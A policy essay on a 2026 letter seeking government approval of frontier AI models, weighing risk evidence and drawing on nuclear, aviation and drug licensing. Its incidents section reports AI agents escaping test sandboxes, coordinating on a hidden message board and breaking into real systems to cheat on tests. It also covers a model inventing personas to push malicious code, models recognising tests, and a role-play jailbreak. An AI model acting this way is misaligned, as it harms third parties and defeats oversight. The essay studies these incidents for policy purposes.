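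Humans First may use Action Network simply because it kept its old software when it relaunched. The group started with left-wing organizers on its staff, who would have known the platform well. At least one came from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposes Trump. The platform is therefore good evidence of the group's origins but not of who controls it now. Berrien also treats the group's claim to be nonpartisan as a retreat from its "America First" label, but the group called itself nonpartisan first.

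Other accusations are weaker. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, calculated that the effective altruist movement had spent $5.9 billion over six years. That figure covers left-of-center causes, grantmaking and lobbying across the whole movement, and doesn't show how much reached Humans First. Logan Dobson of the consulting firm Targeted Victory claimed that AI had generated the protesters in a Humans First photograph, but Transformer found that he was apparently wrong.

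Humans First would also have to be under someone else's control to be a front, and neither Schachtel nor Berrien shows that CAIS or its donors decide what it does. Jason Hausenloy, the policy lead at CAIS, said in a personal capacity that the group was aligned with his organization's mission, but that doesn't show that CAIS controls it. Some of the group's early activity is hard to reconcile with the theory that it is a front. At the New York town hall, it asked politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies, including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. Kremer says she had not heard of effective altruism until a few months before she spoke to Transformer, and that some of her team probably still don't know what it is.

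Schachtel concedes that Bannon's doubts about AI may be genuine and rooted in years of commentary. The organizers of the coalition "didn't build these views", he writes. "They harvested them." That seems about right, and a good deal of ordinary political organizing works the same way. If Bannon and three dozen pastors already distrusted AI companies, the letter still reflects their own opinion, even though money helped gather their signatures.

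The accusers have interests of their own. Schachtel is also a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, and Transformer places him among the accelerationists. Marc Andreessen, who called Thayer's discovery "concerning", is a venture capitalist with large investments in AI. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille, co-leads the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen's firm and by Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Kremer told the Washington Examiner, "I'm not for sale," and said that plenty of people in Washington had taken money from the AI industry and would not speak out. The CAIS loan still matters, but the accusers' interests deserve the same scrutiny.

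The charge still did damage. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported in August that conservative outlets were disavowing Humans First, which was by then organizing data center protests. A source familiar with the administration said that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all". An anonymous source like this has reason to belittle the administration's critics, but the remark mattered because Humans First had presented itself as the voice of Trump's base, and access was part of what it offered. Barron replied that the group's people had supported Trump from the beginning and that the president would eventually understand what his base wanted.

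### Criticism from the left

Some on the left have instead suspected CAIS of helping the AI industry. Spitfire News recalled an earlier Politico report in which critics called CAIS and similar groups a "smokescreen" for the biggest AI companies. On this theory, warnings about human extinction make the companies' products seem impressive and help them get the rules they want. CAIS disputed this. Spitfire's reporter stopped short of saying that AI companies were fooling the people at the New York town hall, whom she found thoughtful and worried about real problems.

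Schachtel thinks that CAIS wants to restrain the American AI industry, while these critics think it serves the industry's leaders, and they cannot both be entirely right. Some of the money behind AI safety work comes from people who, like Moskovitz, have also invested in AI companies, which adds to both suspicions.

Spitfire's other objection was about who would hold the new powers. Nearly everyone at the town hall raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them. Yet the group was promoting Florida's AI Bill of Rights, which would probably require companies to check users' ages and therefore collect identity documents from adults too. The newsletter argued that progressives who help pass such laws rarely get a say in how Republican officials enforce them. The objection applies more strongly to the veto that the May letter asked for, though Kremer's side had less reason to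 worry about it while Trump was in office.

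## The dangers the letter names and the evidence for them

The signatories name dangers in six areas, and in May 2026 the evidence for them varied widely. Government testers had published scores for AI models' hacking ability, and AI companies had said for a year that they could not rule out their models helping with biological weapons. The evidence on financial markets was little more than simulations. In the passage Gizmodo quoted, the signatories warn about systems "deployed recklessly or without proper safeguards", but most of the alarming events of the following summer involved models that companies were still training or testing.

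### Cyberattacks and critical infrastructure

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its test results for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These exercises test skills one at a time, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must chain dozens of steps across several machines.

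Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. A test range called "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

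AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos finished the same range, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts. The first version of Mythos that AISI tested and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each finished it in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, the gap between three and six could be partly luck. The newer Mythos also finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. That range centers on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment, so it is the test closest to the letter's claim about critical infrastructure.

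Both ranges are easier than a real target. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. So the letter's phrase "can now, or soon will be able to" was fair for hacking, as long as "now" applied only to weakly defended networks.

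The word "soon" was also fair. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and estimates the length of task that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then both beat the trend. They also came close to the limit of what the test can measure. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth once AISI lifted its cap on how much text the model could process.

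Skeptics still thought Anthropic had exaggerated. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, separates exploiting a known flaw from finding a new one. Mythos clearly stood out at exploiting known flaws. On an index that combines about fifteen benchmarks, it was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a margin of error from three to thirteen months.

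Mythos's advantage at finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had just paid for an enormous search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

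In September 2025, before the letter, hackers with links to China had also used Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations. CircleID reports that only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and that the AI carried out 80–90% of the operation without direct human control. The hackers got past its safeguards by telling it to act as a cybersecurity employee.

Since then the number of known software flaws has risen sharply. By mid-November 2026, the year's total had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The total counts flaws rather than attacks, and includes those that defenders report for repair. Attackers exploited a steady share of the flaws, near 1.4%, so the number exploited also rose to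 about twice the 2025 figure.

Hacking is probably the danger that best suits a check before release, because testers can measure it and a delay gives defenders time to repair their software. Defenders might not gain much time, though. In July AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. AISI had also published an automated way of breaking the safeguards on the best-defended systems, so a model that won approval because of its safeguards might not stay safe.

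### Biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI were taking precautions against this danger in 2025. In May, Anthropic put stricter protections around Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In July, OpenAI added similar protections to its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, described models that beat PhD-level scientists at answering troubleshooting questions about laboratory work.

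A model that answers questions well does not necessarily make a novice competent in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. Some could use AI models and the others only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the workflow, against about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. The models were nearly a year old by the time of the letter, so the trial casts more doubt on the letter's claim about what models "can now" do than on its claim about what they will "soon" do.

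Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These attempts are evidence of intent, but only weak evidence that the model would have helped.

The case for official testing is stronger here than the record of harm might suggest. A company can't easily judge how close a model's answers come to real weapons work, but some government scientists can, using knowledge they cannot publish. Waiting for proof would be reckless because one failure could kill a great many people.

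The letter's remedy, however, covers only frontier models, and biologists also use smaller, specialized ones. In October AISI examined leaving dangerous material out of the training data as a safeguard for open-weight protein models. The method worked, but further training might undo it.

### Elections

The obvious worries about elections are persuasion and fakery, and by May 2026 there was decent experimental evidence on persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports that nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots, and that the conversations shifted opinions. Training a model to persuade made more difference than making it larger, and the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A rule aimed at the most powerful models may therefore miss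 less powerful ones that have been trained to persuade effectively.

Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), which cites Poynter. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party, Trump's party.

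Some of these ads just used AI in place of stock footage. Others were deepfakes, including a monologue that a Texas Senate candidate never delivered. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by October 11. More than 70% of them did not disclose their use of AI. These figures do not measure whether the ads changed any votes.

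Government approval of new frontier models would have prevented very little of this. Campaigns can make such videos with models that are already public, and a fake monologue needs no capability that a security tester would flag. A disclosure rule with a penalty would deal with undisclosed fakes more directly. There is also good reason to keep an approval office away from election material, because officials who serve the president would otherwise judge what political speech a model may produce.

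### Financial markets

The public evidence that AI can manipulate financial markets is thin, and much of it comes from simulations. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulated market in which trading programs learned, without communicating, to keep their profits high at other traders' expense. These programs were much simpler than a frontier model, so the letter's rule would not have covered them. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 went along with price-fixing in a business exercise and rationalized it, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. That result is worrying, but it falls far short of showing that the model could move a real market.

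The worry about theft has better support. The benchmarks that Epoch AI combined include a set of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability that Anthropic tested. But this kind of theft is hacking with a financial target, so a test for hacking would detect it.

Manipulation depends on what traders do with a model and on how many others do the same thing at once. A tester who examines only the model can see little of that. Regulators who already watch trading seem better placed to catch it.

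### Military systems

It is hard to tell what the signatories feared for the armed forces. If they meant that an enemy might break into military networks, the evidence on hacking applies. If they meant the military's own use of AI, the evidence includes some published war games. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of imaginary countries in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, and much of what armed forces have learned since is presumably classified.

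Approval before public release would add little here. The Pentagon can already refuse to buy a model that fails its own tests, and a government veto over new models would not prevent uses that the government itself wants. According to Gizmodo, the biggest sticking points in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic were domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon would not rule out.

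### The break-ins of summer 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The company had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped that environment and searched for the answers to the test.

An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to training runs that spring. On May 12, three days before Humans First sent its letter, an agent (a model working through a task on its own) left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet.

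Such notes grew into a message board. In July, agents that were supposed to work separately used it to share discoveries, and eventually ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. An internal OpenAI team had noticed some of this behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not see its significance. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI's alarm went off three days later.

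The agents' motive, if they can be said to have one, was to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the test also checked how a model got its answer, which OpenAI's version did not.

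In another case, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system on June 18, but the company did not tell the Australian authorities until September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

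By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June. It rated two of the last four "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes traces that outside researchers found of agents, apparently OpenAI's, misusing the web access they had been given. The agents found access keys that people had left exposed and used them to pull data from an FBI crime-statistics site. They also edited a high school teacher's chemistry wiki close to 30 times between May and July, leaving links to help each other. One of their tasks, about cancer statistics in Iowa, looks more like a training exercise than a customer's request, but the researchers could see only what the agents had left behind.

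OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. A contractor, Irregular, had built the exercises, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet although the instructions said otherwise:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
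- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public repository. During the hour or so that it was available, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic at first attributed this more to the setup than to the models, but it retracted much of that explanation in September. By then it had found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. It had also rerun parts of the Mythos 5 episode with stronger signs that the internet was real. In those reruns, the model generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward treating its surroundings as a simulation. It also admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us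 that misalignment of this severity was present".

Meta had a similar accident with the same contractor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta told a model to hack a fictitious company in an internal test, and that the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. Google's models also entered three companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

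Agents have also caused incidents in government tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, for which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organizations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people online to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but said that it had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

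Where the circumstances are reasonably clear, the break-ins happened while somebody was training or testing a model, so a rule that applies only at release would not have stopped them. Requiring approval before a company's own staff could use a model would not have helped much either, because an official needs test results to decide, and the testing itself went wrong. More compulsory testing could even cause more accidents like these unless the testers contain the models better. Containment rules for developers and their contractors would have been more useful. So would a duty to report break-ins promptly, since Australia did not hear about its own for nearly three months.

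The incidents do strengthen the signatories' case in another way. By August, models had broken into real companies that nobody had told them to attack, whereas in May a skeptic could object that the test scores came from undefended practice networks. In September AISI reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Fortune (2026) reported that, in OpenAI's own tests, Astra's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehavior than its predecessor's had. An official with a veto could act on findings like these before a release, but only if the tests caught the problem, and Anthropic's tests had not.

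Released models also carry protections that the test versions lacked. Anthropic says the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. An official deciding on a release would therefore usually review a safer version than the one that had already caused trouble inside the company.

| Risk | Evidence by December 2026 | Relevance of approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Strong: government test scores, a real espionage campaign and break-ins at real companies | High, but open-weight models catch up within months |
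| Critical infrastructure | Moderate: Mythos completed a simulated attack on an undefended industrial network | High, with the same limit |
| Biological weapons | Mixed: strong scores on laboratory questions, little measured help to novices in one trial of 2025 models | High for frontier models, low for specialized open-weight ones |
| Elections | Strong for widespread use of AI in ads, weak for any effect on votes | Low: models already public are enough |
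| Financial markets | Thin: mostly simulations, with better evidence for theft than for manipulation | Low, except where the danger is hacking |
| Military systems | Thin in public: old war games, apart from the evidence on hacking | Low: the Pentagon controls its own purchases |
| Break-ins during training and testing | Strong: disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI | Very low: the harm comes before release |

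## How an approval system for AI models would work

The May letter cited nuclear materials and aircraft as dangerous things the government already controls. People who want AI licensing often add medicines, and so did Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers. Companies in these industries need a federal agency's permission before they go ahead, and the agencies have spent decades working out details that the letter left open, such as what counts as passing.

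### Nuclear reactors

Releasing a model is more like starting up a reactor than handling nuclear materials. Starting up a reactor requires a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes a traditional route with two steps, a permit to build the plant and a license to run it.

The applicant first submits a Safety Analysis Report on the plant's design, its site and how it would respond to hypothetical accidents, along with an environmental assessment. NRC staff check that the application is complete, hold a public meeting near the site, then compare the plans with the regulations, which cover subjects from seismology to the applicant's technical qualifications. An independent committee of experts also reviews the application and advises the five-member Commission. The law requires a public hearing before a construction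 permit is issued, and members of the public can petition to take part as full parties.

The standard is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" for workers, the public and the environment (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2024). That wording alone would settle very little, so the standard depends on detailed regulations that spell out what it requires.

The NRC mostly checks the applicant's evidence rather than producing its own. Since 1989 a company has also been able to apply for a combined license to build and operate a plant. Its application must list the inspections and tests it will perform and the results that count as passing, and the plant cannot start until the NRC verifies that it has passed. The NRC then oversees the plant for the rest of its life.

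Nuclear licensing takes years. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, and the NRC authorized the construction permit in March 2026 (NRC, 2026). The company still needs an operating license. Two years is quick by past standards, since the NRC's earlier schedule gave staff 30 to 42 months just for the safety evaluation of a new reactor. The NRC cut that to 18 months in May 2025, when Trump ordered faster licensing. Humans First therefore cited nuclear regulation as a model of strictness to a president who thought it was too slow.

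### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design with a type certificate and its manufacture with a production certificate. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases:

1. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the aircraft and applies. The FAA assigns a project manager.
2. The FAA sets the "certification basis", the exact rules that this design must meet. If the design has features that the existing rules do not cover, the FAA can add special conditions.
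3. The manufacturer drafts a plan for showing that it complies with each rule, and the FAA decides whether the methods are sound.
4. The FAA audits the factory and its quality controls.
5. The manufacturer runs ground and flight tests. The FAA inspects the prototypes and oversees the flights.
6. The FAA issues the type certificate.
7. The FAA issues the production certificate.

Certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, and certifying a major change to an approved type takes three to five, according to the FAA. The agency keeps overseeing an aircraft's airworthiness after it enters service.

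The FAA has more than 1,300 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists working on certification, but it cannot check everything itself. Federal law lets it delegate some of the work to manufacturers' employees, who inspect aircraft and can issue certain certificates on its behalf. The United States has used this kind of delegation in aviation safety since the 1920s.

The 737 MAX is a well-known failure of this system. Boeing applied in January 2012, and the FAA approved the plane in March 2017 as a modified version of an existing 737. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

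The FAA says that its own experts tested MCAS in flight and that it has "never allowed companies to police themselves". Even if both statements are true, the FAA approved a plane with a fatal flaw after a five-year review that included government test pilots. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers disclose every new system and planned change in a single document at the start of such a review, according to the text of the law reprinted by CustomsMobile. The same law set up a panel of 24 experts to examine Boeing's safety culture, and the panel made 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA. Since 2022 the FAA has also required manufacturers to investigate and report any interference with employees who do work on the FAA's behalf.

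An AI office would face a similar problem, because the people who best understand a new model work for the company that wants to sell it.

### Drugs

A drug company must submit animal and toxicity data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a drug on people. The human trials then grow in size, and only about 25–30% of drugs in the large third phase move on to the next phase.

The company then files an application that must include every study it has done. Physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists each review the part of it in their field, while inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. The team makes a recommendation and a senior official decides, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. A company that disagrees can appeal.

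The FDA does little testing of its own. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, a drug's benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks for the patients it is meant for. A drug with terrible side effects can therefore pass if the disease is deadly and has no other treatment. The agency has generally expected two good clinical trials, in case the first result was luck, but that may be changing. The Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA's expedited drug reviews are hailed in some quarters* (2026) reports that Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, wrote that the agency would start requiring only one.

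The FDA's review of a new drug takes six to ten months once the application is complete. The GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (2020) found that the agency largely keeps to its timetable, which is tied to a law that lets it collect fees from drug companies. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* describes a newer pilot that aims to finish reviews in one to two months without lowering the standard for approval. The pilot suggests that officials can review an application much faster than they usually do, but the trials needed to support it still take years.

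After the FDA approves a drug, it keeps reviewing reports of problems and can add warnings, because no one can know everything about a drug's safety when it goes on sale, as Biotility, a University of Florida program, points out.

### Building the AI equivalent

OpenAI published its own design for an approval system on June 2, 2026, and Anthropic published one on June 10. Both companies would need approval for their models, so they have an interest in how the rules turn out. Neither design is quite what Humans First asked for, but the two designs and the older agencies' practice together cover most of what an approval system would need.

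**Threshold.** Officials have to know which models need review before anyone has tested them. Anthropic (2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An accountant could check most of these criteria. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

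The developer would submit a counterpart of the Safety Analysis Report, describing what the model can do, how someone could misuse it, which safeguards the developer has added and how much risk remains. Anthropic wants companies to publish most of this, with redactions for trade secrets and security. The agency would also need the model itself, including a version without safeguards. CAISI already receives such versions.

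**Tests.** The developer would test first, and government experts would repeat or extend the most important tests. Anthropic lists four areas: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up research in ways that make the other dangers worse. This is in one respect easier than testing drugs or aircraft, because a tester can run many copies of a model at once, while a clinical trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse.

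**Standard.** The agency would have to write down what counts as passing before the first application arrives. This is the hardest part.

At the FDA, staff make a recommendation and one senior official decides. This method would suit AI better than the NRC's hearings, because a model may be out of date within a year. The official should have a deadline and give reasons in writing. Anthropic would also require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard and let developers challenge its decisions in court on a fast schedule. These requirements would make it harder to use the system against a disliked company.

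An approval could come with conditions, such as limiting who may use the model at first or requiring the company to watch for misuse. Anthropic proposes that developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, while Australia waited almost three months to hear about the incident involving its Medicare portal.

A new version of an approved model would need another review only if it were significantly more capable or had weaker safeguards. Anthropic uses these two criteria to decide when a developer must publish new safety documentation, and an agency could use them too.

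The older systems also suggest requiring approval earlier than the letter proposed. A drug company must go to the FDA before it tests a drug on people, a utility needs a permit before it builds a reactor, and the FAA sets its rules for an aircraft long before the first test flight. The signatories wanted approval before deployment, but by then the company's staff may have been using the finished model for weeks. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers approval at three points: before training, before a company publishes the weights, and before it sells access. A containment check before dangerous tests would fit the older systems' pattern, and it would have been more likely to prevent the summer's break-ins than a check before sale.

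### An illustration of the workload

The numbers of developers, models and updates here are illustrative. Suppose five developers each submit four covered models a year, for a total of 20 reviews. The average number of reviews under way at any time is the number per year multiplied by the length of each review in years. Reviews of 90 and 30 days are worth comparing because the White House cut the review period in its executive order from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed it, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*.

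| Reviews per year | Length of each review | Average number under way |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 days | 4.9 |
| 20 | 30 days | 1.6 |
| 60 | 90 days | 14.8 |

The last row shows the workload if each of the 20 models gets two updates that need a full review. The rule on updates therefore affects the workload as much as the length of each review does, although the length gets far more attention. The queue would also rise and fall around these averages, because rival companies often release models within days of each other.

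Five reviews at a time is a lot for CAISI, though it would not be many for a typical federal agency. If the office spent its entire $15 million budget on reviews, it would have $750,000 for each of 20 reviews or $250,000 for each of 60, with nothing left for its other work.

The delay would also hurt developers. Closed models lead open-weight ones at hacking by four to seven months, and a 90-day wait would use up much of that lead. At the NRC's pace, an agency could still be reviewing a model long after anyone could download an equivalent.

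### Where the comparison with older industries is weak

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as licensing that depends at least partly on required experiments. They conclude that it would fit frontier AI poorly if applied simplistically. The most serious difficulty is probably the lack of any agreed measure of "safe enough".

The FDA can weigh benefits against risks because each drug has an intended use. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and the people who benefit from it are often not the ones it puts at risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a long-running dispute over whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Regulating models has the advantage of putting the burden on a few developers and leaving everyone else free to use the technology. But the regulator then has to judge a model without knowing what people will do with it.

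The science of evaluating models is also immature. Khan (2026) reviews OpenAI's proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology. She writes that even hacking and weapons capabilities lack agreed methods of evaluation, and that loss of control is harder still to measure. Agreeing on the definitions could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later the government had not settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

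In a dispute that summer, for example, Amazon had flagged a way to bypass the safeguards on an Anthropic model, and the government and the industry had no common view of how severe such a bypass must be to cause alarm. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that one person familiar with the matter thought a shared scale might have avoided the restrictions that followed.

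Supporters of approval can fairly answer that the NRC's standard is vague too, and that regulators learned to apply it by writing detailed rules. But that took decades, and reactors changed slowly. An AI agency might do better to begin with hacking, where it can set a concrete test, such as whether a model with its safeguards on can take over a simulated network. It would still have to keep replacing the test as models improved. Mark and Scher favor approval, but they warn that the normal procedure for changing federal rules may be too slow for AI.

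#### Models that change after release

After release, developers update their models and change the filters around them and the tools the models can use, so the system customers have in December may differ considerably from the one officials approved in June. Reviewing every change would overwhelm the agency. But if it reviewed only new models, a company could get a tightly restricted version approved and then loosen the restrictions.

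The 737 MAX is a useful warning because the FAA was reviewing changes to a familiar design, and one of them proved deadly. Congress's remedy, a full list of changes at the start, would be easy to apply to AI. Developers could send the agency a short notice of each change, and officials could decide which changes to test. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also calls for clear thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation, but it does not suggest any.

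Some critics think the approach relies too much on one test. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) argues for measures throughout development and use, rather than a single intervention in a laboratory. Drug regulation supports this view, since the FDA keeps collecting evidence after it approves a drug.

#### Models that recognize a test

A model might detect from its instructions or surroundings that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a customer, which a drug in a clinical trial cannot do. Volkswagen similarly built diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Regulators could blame the company for that, but a model could develop this behavior in training without anyone intending it.

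Anthropic's models made the opposite mistake in the summer's break-ins. They attacked real systems partly because they treated the real internet as a simulation. A model's behavior may depend on whether it believes the situation is real, so a test that it recognizes as a test is weak evidence of how it will behave after release.

Testers can make their exercises more realistic and compare the results with records of ordinary use. They can also measure what a model can do rather than how it behaves, which helps unless the model holds back on purpose. None of this is certain to work, and Anthropic's own checks before release missed how severe the problem was in its models. An approval should therefore count for less on how a model will behave than on what it can do, and monitoring after release should count for more.

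#### Too few experts

Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan, more than five times its current budget, according to the Institute for Progress. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way that supports mandatory vetting, Sexton (2026) also considers the office's budget too small for it to assess models systematically.

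Money would solve part of the problem. The draft House bill by Obernolte and Trahan implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Khan. She thinks computing power is the cheaper part, and that it is harder to set up classified computer systems and hire experts, whom AI companies pay far more. Congress could also charge developers for reviews, as the FDA does. At $2 million per review, 20 reviews would bring in $40 million, a tiny sum for companies of this size.

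The people best qualified to evaluate frontier models have mostly worked at the companies that make them, and many will want to go back. Khan calls for rules on conflicts of interest and for waiting periods before officials return to industry. These rules would make the jobs still harder to fill, but the government would probably have to accept that.

#### Foreign open-weight models

The NRC licenses a nuclear plant at a particular site, and the FAA can refuse to certify a foreign aircraft. Regulators can't stop model weights at the border in the same way.

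OpenAI suggests that federal agencies keep unevaluated frontier models off government systems and stop buying products that depend on such models for sensitive work. That would protect the government and give foreign developers a reason to submit their models, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from downloading a foreign model. Anthropic would combine rules for developers with spending on defenses against biological attacks and hacking, wherever the capability comes from.

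Approval would still have some use despite this problem, because the most capable models have mostly come from American companies and a few months' delay gives defenders time to repair software. But the benefit is temporary, and each extra week of review adds less protection as open-weight models catch up.

### Conditional approval

Drug regulation offers a way to act before all the evidence is in. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to promising treatments for serious diseases, based on an early sign that is likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials, and the FDA may withdraw its approval if those trials fail. Many HIV drugs reached patients this way.

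An AI agency could approve a model conditionally, first for a limited group, such as security teams or vetted companies, and then widen access as evidence came in. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos on its own initiative. Conditional approval would also make it easier to decide whether a model is "safe enough", because an official would not have to settle every doubt at once. But restricted access can fail, as it did with Mythos, and conditional approval would not work for an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

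### Independent auditors and Brundage's alternative

Outside auditors could make up for some of the government's lack of experts. Anthropic wants every large developer to hire an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish an opinion. It expects companies to look for the most lenient evaluator, so it suggests that agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Illinois already requires an annual outside audit for large-scale models. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes a system that would combine audits with a license for every frontier model.

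Khan doubts that private auditors are the obvious choice. Few qualified ones exist, and they would depend on fees from the companies they examine. The government uses certified private assessors elsewhere when it has too many cases to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. With so few, government staff might start sooner and stay independent more easily. The illustration above supports her on the small number of cases, but not on hiring.

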